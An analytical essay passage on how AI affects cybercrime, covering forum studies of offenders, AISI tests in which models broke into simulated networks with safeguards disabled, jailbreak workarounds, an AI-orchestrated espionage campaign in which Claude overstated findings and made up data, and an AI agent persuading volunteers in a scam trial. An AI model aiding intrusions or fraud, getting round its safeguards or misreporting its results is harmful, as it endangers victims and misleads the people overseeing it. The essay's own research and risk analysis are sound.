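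The researchers found that AI mainly helped people who could already code. These users asked chatbots for the kind of help they used to find through search engines and programmers' websites, often for a day job or a harmless hobby. When they used AI for crime, they mostly used it for ordinary programming. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software vulnerability.

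Beginners got little from chatbots. They could ask for a program but couldn't tell which part was wrong when it failed, and experienced members sometimes mocked the results. Sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, and many people asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it did nothing special. Beginners also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not replace.

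This can be reconciled with the RAND trial, in which novices gained more from AI than people with technical backgrounds. The trial's participants had to solve a set problem, whereas a novice on a forum can often take a script that someone else has already got working. An AI that helps the novice write a worse version of that script provides no uplift.

Offenders adopted AI most where they already automated heavily and a mediocre product was good enough. They used it to fill websites with text that might earn advertising money, make social media bots look less mechanical, and produce messages and pictures for romance scams. The returns were often small, with some schemes bringing in only a few hundred dollars a week after plenty of human editing. Offenders also sold fake sexual images of real women, which do serious harm even when the market is small and profits are low.

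In contrast, the researchers found almost no discussion before 2026 of using AI agents for the dull work of running botnets or attack-for-hire services. Nobody seemed to be selling such a service, although much of the work could in theory be automated. In the first half of 2026, some users began to automate administrative chores. AI coding assistants also became normal, as they had in legitimate companies, but they seemed to bring in little extra income. People would announce projects they had finished with AI, then complain that they could not make money from them.

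### How much the safeguards helped

Hughes and colleagues, who are sceptical of many claims about AI, were surprised to find that safeguards on mainstream models worked fairly well. From late 2024, users complained that workarounds were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Alternatives to the mainstream models were slower and less capable. A determined person could still get around the safeguards, but a business needs a method that works every day, so repeated small failures made large operations harder to sustain.

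The trade in abusive images provides indirect evidence. The existence of paid services suggests that safeguards kept some people out, since customers would hardly pay a specialist for something that any chatbot would make for them. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking prices over time. A fall might indicate that safeguards had weakened, but it might equally mean that more sellers had entered the market.

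### Two possible futures

The researchers describe a low and a high scenario for how AI could affect cybercrime. They call the low one "Vibercrime", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. In this scenario, skilled offenders work somewhat faster but spend part of the time they save checking the results. More beginners enter the trade and sell fragile products they do not understand. One programmer can look after more projects, so gangs may need fewer staff, but they commit much the same crimes in much the same way.

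In the high scenario, which the researchers name "Stand-Alone Complex" after a science-fiction series, a customer could buy a nearly complete criminal gang in software. AI agents would do most of the work that separate suppliers and employees do now. People would still have to repair the system and respond to the police, but one person could run a business that once needed many. They offer the scenario as a way to think about automation, not as a prediction.

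They saw elements of both, though the evidence up to July 2026 fits the low scenario much better. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, Collier told industry "don't panic yet". He saw more immediate danger in companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which would leave them open to attacks that take little effort or skill. AI would then create more easy targets, and crime could rise even if offenders learned nothing new.

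### When more effort earns less

Even in the high scenario, the number of infected computers would grow by much less than operators' effort. Botnet operators compete to infect the same badly protected computers, and attack-for-hire services compete for the same customers. If AI let every operator work ten times as fast, they would run out of unclaimed machines sooner, and some would probably put more effort into taking machines from each other.

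Hughes and colleagues saw that the market was already saturated for people who fill websites with cheap text to earn advertising money. Search engines had begun to answer questions with AI summaries, so fewer readers clicked through to their sites. The owners used AI to publish more pages, which made up for lower earnings per page but crowded the market further. Suppose 100 owners share £20,000 a week in advertising money, or £200 each. If they all publish ten times as many pages and the total stays the same, each still earns £200. If AI also attracts another 100 people, the average falls to £100.

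Romance scammers reported a similar problem, because some lonely people now talked to chatbots openly sold as companions and others had become suspicious of anyone who sounded automated. A few offenders responded by offering fewer victims more personal attention at a higher price. So saturation may change the type of crime as well as limiting its volume.

Harm can grow even when offenders' total income does not. In the advertising example, the owners earn no more in total, but search engine users have to get past ten times as many worthless pages. Fraud can work the same way, because people who never lose money still have to deal with the messages and may stop trusting genuine ones.

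### What the forums may miss

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that larger and more secretive groups may not appear on open forums, but argue that if AI had transformed cybercrime, somebody would have started selling tools, guides or services based on it. Earlier innovations spread this way. The argument is persuasive for a change that affects thousands of people, but weaker for a method that a few groups have discovered. If the method works only until others copy it, those groups may earn more by using it than by selling it.

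The forum data end in July, so the study may be right about its own period but a poor guide to the end of the year. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September 2026 that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing security fixes. In November, Martin reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, and the forum data cannot show whether ordinary offenders took part in it.

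Novice cybercriminals never got far by writing their own tools. They became dangerous once skilled people packaged tools and rented them out. Novices also got little from AI when they used it directly, but if someone packages and rents out AI agents, customers will not need to know how to instruct a model or correct its mistakes. The lack of such a market before 2026 is therefore more reassuring than the failures of individual beginners, and it would be an important warning if one appeared.

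### Programmers without jobs

AI could also affect cybercrime through the legal labour market. Discussion of AI and employment rose sharply on the forums during 2025. One freelance web developer complained that AI had filled the market with self-described professionals and that clients had become impossible to find. In 2026 others reported falling prices for software work, and some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs and a weak job market could push skilled developers towards crime, and that this may become the most important way AI disrupts cybercrime.

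The idea fits Becker's theory, but the forum posts show anxiety and lost work. The researchers did not track anyone moving from a legitimate job into crime, and many unemployed programmers would presumably look for other work first.

Those who did turn to crime would belong to the group that AI already helps most. They might automate the chores that exhaust the people running rented services, making those services larger and more reliable. But in ordinary, high-volume crime, they would face the same shortage of victims and customers as everyone else. They could do more damage in crimes that still require scarce expertise, such as breaking into a well-defended company.

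## Breaking into defended networks: where expert time is scarce

A well-run company fixes known weaknesses quickly, limits what each account can reach and employs people to watch for intruders. Breaking into its network has normally taken professionals with years of practice, and there are few of them. This is the kind of cybercrime that a shortage of skill most plausibly holds back. AI also became much better at these break-ins during 2026.

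### Where the hours go

An intruder has to find a way in, extend that access to other parts of the network, and then achieve their aim, such as copying documents or shutting systems down.

The easiest way into a network is a known weakness that the target has not fixed, and finding one takes more patience than talent. Against a careful target, the intruder may need a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Someone then has to search a lot of code for a mistake and work out how to exploit it. These are different skills, and an expert can spend weeks on either without success.

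Extending access takes expert time because no two networks are alike. The intruder has to understand an unfamiliar system and recover when something fails, preferably without alerting anyone. Much of the knowledge needed for this is tacit. Achieving the intruder's aim is often the simplest part, since copying files takes little skill, although disrupting a power station requires knowing how power stations work.

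People who can break into defended networks take a long time to train. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the "practitioner" level as three to ten years of experience in cybersecurity, and the "expert" level as more than ten.

Prices give a rough idea of how scarce the best skills are. On the anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, code for exploiting a software flaw had a median price of about $5. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys flaws and sells them to governments, publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. The cheap code presumably worked only on flaws that careful organisations had already fixed. Part of Crowdfense's offer paid for secrecy, because a flaw loses most of its value once the manufacturer learns of it. Even so, an offer a million times higher suggests that few people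 can do the work.

Few customers besides governments can pay that much, and governments also employ their own specialists. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, officials say Britain faces several nationally significant attacks each week, most of them driven by hostile foreign states. That fits a shortage of expertise among everyone else. But states also want things that criminals don't, such as diplomatic secrets, so they might dominate serious intrusions even if skill were plentiful.

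### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

AISI tests whether models can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The test's design made the attack considerably easier, because the model began with access to the network, AISI had planted weaknesses along the route, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

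In a long chain, a small improvement at each step makes finishing much more likely. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, three successes in ten would imply a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and raising that to 98.4% would double the chance of finishing. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before.

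AISI also tracks the length of narrower cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of them.

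The next test network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers followed many recommended practices and did not plant a route for a model to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no log-in details. AISI told them only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

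| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, industrial | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
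| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, still far above any result from the spring. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

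How the models succeeded may matter more than how often they did. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. Working out a new method on an unfamiliar system is much closer to what organisations pay experts for than copying known methods, which would be explicit knowledge.

AISI noted several limits to the result, which Zorz sets out. The models ran with their safeguards disabled. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position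 than AISI intended.

Most of these limits made the attack easier than a real one, but the network also lacked the forgotten old systems and the employees who might make mistakes that make most real networks easier to break into. The configuration error helped the models, but it also shows that a specialist firm and a government institute can spend five months securing a small network and still overlook something. The largest remaining uncertainty is probably the effect of the missing defenders, since a 15-hour run gives an alert security team plenty of time to act.

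### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Outsiders had trouble judging how much of this was new because Anthropic restricted access to selected companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) collects the public evidence and treats finding a flaw separately from exploiting one.

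The evidence was clear that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and put the model's lead over the trend since early 2025 at about seven months (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good. Epoch AI traced part of that disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and part to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

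The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the companies with access to Mythos Preview had also received up to $100 million in credit to use it, which could have increased the number of flaws found simply by paying for more searching. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from the model being better at finding flaws.

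Software developers reported different results with Mythos Preview. The browser maker Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw. Curl is heavily checked software, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

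If that is right, skill may have stopped being the binding constraint on finding flaws even before Mythos Preview appeared. Older models could have found many of the same mistakes if someone had paid for the search and for experts to check the results. Fewer false alarms then help because they save the experts' time.

Later models have gone further. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. It solved none of the most difficult group of challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

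AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, but it probably means something different by the word, which would explain why its finding may seem to conflict with the last one. A company can configure its network carefully and still depend on ordinary products, while a few products have had years of expert attention from their makers. Attackers who need to defeat those few products probably still need people with rare skills, though perhaps fewer of them.

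### What an intrusion costs

AI can relieve a shortage of expert labour only if it is cheap as well as capable, and in April it was not obviously cheaper than a person. Bowley (2026) roughly estimated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, using AISI's first results, that one successful run by Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500, because most runs failed. An expert who took 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour would have charged $1,750 to $2,660. If the work took 20 hours, as AISI itself estimated, the expert would have charged $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model cost.

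By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a much harder network for $168, about the price of an hour of an expert's time at Bowley's rates. These figures leave out the cost of the person who sets up the model and checks its work. They also use the price of a model without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot buy. But AI's cost advantage is now so large that these errors would hardly matter.

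The same shift appears among the least skilled people. In RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots, almost nobody finished the harder attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI agents that were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

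Sperisen and colleagues showed what an agent can do and inferred what a novice could do with one, without running the trial again with new volunteers. The inference seems sound for exercises like these, since little work was left for a human. It covers only passive systems with flaws that can be found, and the researchers call for tests with active defenders.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The first detailed public account of how attackers use AI in practice, rather than in tests, was Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the intrusion work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

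People directed the operation, and software around Claude divided the work into small technical tasks. Claude worked very fast, making thousands of requests at its peak. But it often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, as Anthropic acknowledged in passages quoted in Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*.

Many security specialists were unimpressed. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* describes some who thought Anthropic had played down the human role. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes others who complained that the company had published no technical traces for defenders to look for. An Anthropic employee told CyberScoop that the company could not reveal everything that pointed to China. Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack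 executed by AI* quotes a research head at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who calls the operation a "bog standard attack" of the kind his team sees every day.

Researchers quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, but AISI's tests show that this stopped being true within months. The objection about missing evidence still stands, because outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure or even tell what it is a percentage of.

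The remark about a bog-standard attack may be the most useful of them, and the case is still important. A state that already had skilled hackers apparently used AI for work they could have done themselves, which suggests their time was scarce. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The gain was probably smaller, because somebody had to check the AI's work for invented findings.

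### The rise since September

A year later such attacks were no longer rare. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, described a marked rise since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by AI agents running on software that security testers had written for their own use. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold in the network, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

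The attackers used familiar weaknesses and ordinary tools, yet the NCSC said that the frameworks running the agents contributed to "an uplift in capability". Martin reported that the agency thought the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. Ordinary methods could still produce that uplift if AI supplied labour instead of rare knowledge, because an attacker with the same tools and a thousand times as many hours can do things that were out of reach before.

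Suppose that one organisation in 500 has left a password where anyone could find it, and that a person can check ten organisations a day. That person would find one password every 50 working days and might well give up. Software that checks 5,000 organisations a day would find ten passwords daily. The software would need no more expertise than the person has, and each check could even be slower, as long as many ran at once. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can now find in minutes.

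The field evidence from late 2026 mainly shows cheap routine labour, while AISI's tests show that the strongest models can also do expert work. Attackers may lack access to those models, or easy targets may still be so common that attackers don't need expert ability. Investigators may also be missing the more skilled attacks. The NCSC described the current agents as noisy and easy to detect, and organisations can only report attacks they notice, so a rise in reports is mostly evidence about the clumsy ones.

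### A misleading statistic

According to the first sentence of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), 84% of the victims in a survey had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals used AI. This is a share of victims, although the headline presents it as a share of attacks. Figures like this can give the impression that AI is already behind most serious cybercrime.

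The share of victims who report AI can be much larger than the share of attacks that involved it. If 100 companies each suffered five attacks, and AI played a part in one attack on each of 84 companies, then 84% of victims could report AI even though it was involved in only 84 of 500 attacks, or about 17%. Victims also see only an email or a locked computer, and seldom learn how the offender produced it. "Used AI" might mean anything from correcting the spelling in a ransom note to running the whole intrusion, and only the latter would be strong evidence about scarce expertise. The survey shows that many victims believe AI is involved, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

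### Noise, and someone to hear it

Detection still protects many networks. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at most kinds of attack but no better at avoiding detection, succeeding in 52% of those tests compared with its predecessor's 51%. This agrees with the NCSC's description of noisy attacks, but the agency warned that later software might be stealthier.

An intruder who sets off alerts fails only if somebody responds to them. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes test attacks on two organisations by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. The testers got into both. Staff at a water facility spotted them quickly and stopped them from going further, whereas a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Two cases prove little about either sector, but the difference lay in what the staff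 did after the break-in. Nobody responded at Zero Energy, which made it more like the government organisation.

### Who can use the strongest models

Developers try to keep their best models from attackers. Mythos Preview is subject to limits, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for forbidden cyber help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test attempts to get such help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test itself, and real attackers may behave differently from the testers.

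These controls don't apply to models that anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best downloadable models of mid-2026 performed about as well as the best restricted models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. They were also cheaper, and their developers could not monitor or withdraw them. If the gap stayed the same, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because it could not tell from its measurements whether downloadable models would reproduce the unusually large advances made since April.

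Exploit writing, the rarest skill, may be spreading more slowly. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the Chinese model completed a simulated network attack in a government test. But on 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in part of a web browser, it never gained full control, while the best comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. Moonshot, the developer, has since released the model for download, which gives attackers a tool that is capable at intrusion but much weaker at writing exploits. The NCSC saw something similar in the autumn, when attackers used cheap downloadable models, or illegally resold access to other models, against old weaknesses.

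### The defenders' own shortage

According to the NCSC, ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. The advice is old, and most of it costs little to follow compared with a break-in. Organisations fail to follow it largely because somebody has to do the work on systems that may be decades old and that the business can't easily switch off. A summary of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

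AI may add to this work faster than it helps with it. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI reveals flaws that have been in software for years. A hospital whose staff can install 100 urgent updates a month might normally receive 60. If that number rose by the same proportion as Epoch AI's count of serious flaws did in May, the hospital would receive about 217 and still have 117 waiting at the end of the month. Many organisations would see a smaller rise, because they don't use all the affected products and some updates install themselves. The danger is greatest while the backlog lasts. Each flaw they fix is gone for good, so software could end up safer than before.

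Defenders can use AI too, but their mistakes do more damage. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, whereas a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a payroll system causes the harm it was meant to prevent. According to a summary, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, who is responsible for security architecture at the agency, considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on. When AISI used AI to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more of its engineers' time gave clearer and more useful results. For now, AI seems to save more labour for attackers than for defenders, and expert time may become scarcer among defenders.

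### Criminals, organised groups and states

Ordinary criminals have the most to gain from cheap skilled labour. They rarely care which company they break into, so they can search widely for one that has overlooked a weakness. Forum users got little from chatbots up to July, but an agent that does the work itself requires much less of them. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the most prominent of the new attack frameworks. More intrusions into poorly defended organisations seem very likely. Without the strongest models, these offenders will probably still have trouble with a company that keeps its systems up to date and responds to alerts.

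Organised groups already have some skilled people, and the vacancies that Murphy and Stone describe suggest they want more. An expert who can supervise several automated intrusions at once can do the work of several experts, so breaking into defended networks is where a shortage of skill most clearly limits harm today. With this automation, ransomware gangs could attack more companies and better-defended ones. Their income might not grow in proportion, because each victim still has to pay and the gang still has to launder the money.

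States have specialists and can wait years for a result, so easier access to expertise mostly changes which targets are worth their effort. A team that once had time only for ministries and weapons makers could also target their suppliers, and a spy agency doesn't need to turn what it steals into cash. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. States could already carry out some attacks of that kind and have mostly held back for political reasons that better software does not remove.

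The change may be larger for states that could never afford to hire hundreds of specialists or pay millions of dollars for a single flaw. A general-purpose model can break into a hardened network for $168. Once a smaller state can get such a model without its safeguards, the advantage that the NCSC saw for highly capable states in 2025 looks less secure.

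## Fraud: the cost of talking to victims

Breaking into a well-defended company takes rare skill, but most of the money people report losing online goes to offenders who persuaded them to hand it over. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which adds up complaints from the public, puts 2025 losses at $20.9 billion, about 85% of them from fraud. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost victims $7.2 billion. Ransomware victims reported only $32 million, although this generally excludes lost business, and some companies gave no figure.

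In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends a stranger online, chats with them for weeks or months and then steers them to a fake investment site. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a former worker who had heard that a ready-made copy of such a site cost a little over $200. The main expense is the labour of chatting, much of it with people who will never pay.

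### The people who do the talking

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most had survived trafficking and worked at the lowest level in scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia where gangs house their staff. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff looked for targets and kept conversations going. The other 13% managed them, ran the technology, laundered the proceeds and took over when it was time to ask for large sums. New workers needed no experience, because the gang trained them and gave them scripts.

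Most of this labour is routine, but insiders consistently described the last stage as a job for senior specialists. Kremer's model also predicts that more skilled workers will handle the later stages, since a clumsy request at the end can waste weeks of work.

The UN human rights office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in these operations. That figure includes some who went willingly, although the office believes that recruiters deceived the majority. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* gives an earlier estimate of at least 120,000 people held and forced to run scams in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. Because the two estimates count different groups, comparing them can't show whether the number of captives has grown.

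Operators confiscate passports, lock the gates and torture people who miss their targets. Survivors interviewed by OHCHR described working days of 16 to 19 hours, and none had received the full salary that recruiters promised. Many had answered adverts for ordinary work, such as restaurant jobs. The gangs seem to lack people willing to work on these terms, but there is little sign of a shortage of people able to do the work.

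Operators do need a steady supply of workers. After raids, they quickly replaced the workers whom police had released. Some offered staff up to $2,000 for each new recruit, and one survivor learned that he could leave only if he found two people to take his place.

Even so, $2,000 looks cheap. OHCHR cites an estimate that the industry in the Mekong region is worth $43.8 billion a year, or about $146,000 for each of 300,000 workers. One survivor's contract required him to bring in a similar amount, $200,000 over 18 months, or about $133,000 a year. These are rough numbers from different sources, and gangs also spend money on guards, buildings and bribes for each worker. But if every extra worker brought in that much, gangs would have good reason to keep recruiting until something else ran short. Perhaps they are still doing so, or perhaps an extra worker already adds far less than the average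 because the easiest victims are taken.

Recruiters tested some applicants' English and typing. A Sri Lankan survivor had to send videos of both, and a Bangladeshi survivor took typing tests during a video interview. Earlier accounts described recruits as mostly educated and multilingual, but OHCHR now finds a wider mix, and one expert had met many survivors who did not know how to use a phone. AI may partly explain this change. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, and routine uses included translation into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. But gangs may instead have lowered their standards because they need thousands of new workers.

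### Which replies are worth answering

Fraudsters spend much of their time on people who never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analysed this as a problem of false positives, meaning targets who cost effort and yield nothing. Following up a reply pays only if

p > C / V,

where p is the chance that the person will pay, C is the cost of the follow-up and V is the gain from someone who does pay. (Herley writes the threshold as C/(G + C), where G is the gain after subtracting the cost. The two are equivalent.)

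Suppose a follow-up costs a fraudster $20 in labour and a victim yields $2,000. The fraudster breaks even if the target has a 1 in 100 chance of paying (20/2,000). If software cuts the cost to $0.20, that threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. A target with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying has an expected yield of $2, which is too little to justify a $20 follow-up but ten times the cost of a $0.20 one.

But a hundredfold fall in cost doesn't produce a hundred times as many victims. In a hypothetical population of 10 million, 1,000 people would pay if the fraudster approached them. The fraudster can't see who they are but can make an informed guess. In one of Herley's illustrative cases, the fraudster ranks a person who would pay above one who wouldn't 90% of the time. Applying that case to the invented costs above gives the most profitable strategy at each cost.

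| Cost of a conversation | People approached who pay | People approached who don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 52 | About 2,900 |
| $0.20 | 818 | About 1.8 million |

The number of victims rises about 16-fold, while the number of people who are bothered but lose no money rises more than 600-fold. Most of the extra nuisance would therefore fall on people who never appear in fraud statistics.

Cheap conversation would also help fraudsters learn to recognise likely victims. According to Herley, fraudsters whose victims are rare have to find many of them to learn the signs, but can't afford the search until they know the signs. If a failed conversation costs next to nothing, they can afford many failures while they learn.

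The question in Herley's title has the same answer. An absurd story about West African riches puts sensible people off before the fraudster spends any time on them, so only the most credulous reply. If that is right, opening messages should become more believable when conversation takes less labour, because doubtful replies become worth answering. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which messages succeed. The absurd emails might just come from beginners who rarely earn anything. The objection weakens Herley's explanation of the emails but not the threshold, which is only arithmetic.

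### A week of messages

Cheap conversation is useful to a fraudster only if people respond to it. Gressel and colleagues tested whether they do, using volunteers who thought they were helping with a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, a stand-in for a fraudulent investment platform.

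Of the 22 people who completed the week, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

Those percentages represent ten people and four people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred the tool. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice. Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings. The volunteers had agreed to chat, so the trial left out the stage at which most strangers ignore the message.

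But AI only needs to do about as well as an exhausted worker, at a lower price, to change the economics of this fraud. The trial makes it plausible that AI can perform that well, and models have improved a good deal since.

Price was still an obstacle when the interviews ended. Insiders said trafficked labour cost less than paying for AI by the message. Fewer than 35% of the recent interviewees described pilots, such as one worker using AI to hold several conversations at once, and Gressel and colleagues heard no reports of a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The researchers expect falling prices and raids on compounds to push gangs towards automation, since software doesn't need a compound. If so, fewer people might end up in forced labour while more lose money to fraud.

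An operator with a captive workforce has less to gain from AI than someone who would have to pay ordinary wages. The largest change may therefore occur outside the compounds, among individuals and small groups who could never have staffed a fraud that takes months of conversation.

Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file, needs much less conversation, but preparing and sending the messages still takes labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that had automated most of this work. Its software sent the emails and monitored for successes, while a person stepped in mainly to refine the process. The case shows that AI can take over the routine work, but it doesn't show that recipients are more likely to fall for the emails.

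Crime figures don't settle that either. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, while AI writing tools were spreading. Yet over the same period complaints from people over 60 rose almost 17-fold, which looks more like a change in how people report or classify these messages than a change in crime.

### When training was the limit

North Korea's fraud against employers is unusual because it required experts. The state places software developers in remote jobs abroad under false identities. They have to pass a technical interview and then do the job every day for an employer who can see their code. Their pay helps fund the state's weapons programme. According to the FBI, North Korea has sent out thousands of these workers, and some have also stolen data from the companies that hired them.

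Anthropic (2025) argued in an August threat report that the need to train workers had probably limited the scheme. The regime used to train workers for years at elite universities, so it could deploy only as many as it could train. The people using the accounts it investigated seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they were holding down engineering jobs. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with doing a job they already had. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic (2025) called the regime's training capacity "a major bottleneck" that AI had eliminated.

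The cautious version is easier to defend, because Anthropic could see what these workers asked for but not how many more of them the regime had wanted to deploy before AI. Its sample may also be skewed towards less skilled workers, since skilled developers ask fewer naive questions and so reveal less.

If AI did remove the bottleneck, the number of infiltrated companies should have risen, and there is some sign that it did. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had counted more than 320 in 12 months, up 220%. But CrowdStrike counts only the cases it comes across, and it finds more of them when employers are alert to the problem. It also attributed most of the infiltrators' success to automating the work of getting and keeping jobs. That automation could have let the same trained people hold more jobs each, in which case AI relieved a shortage of time as well as training.

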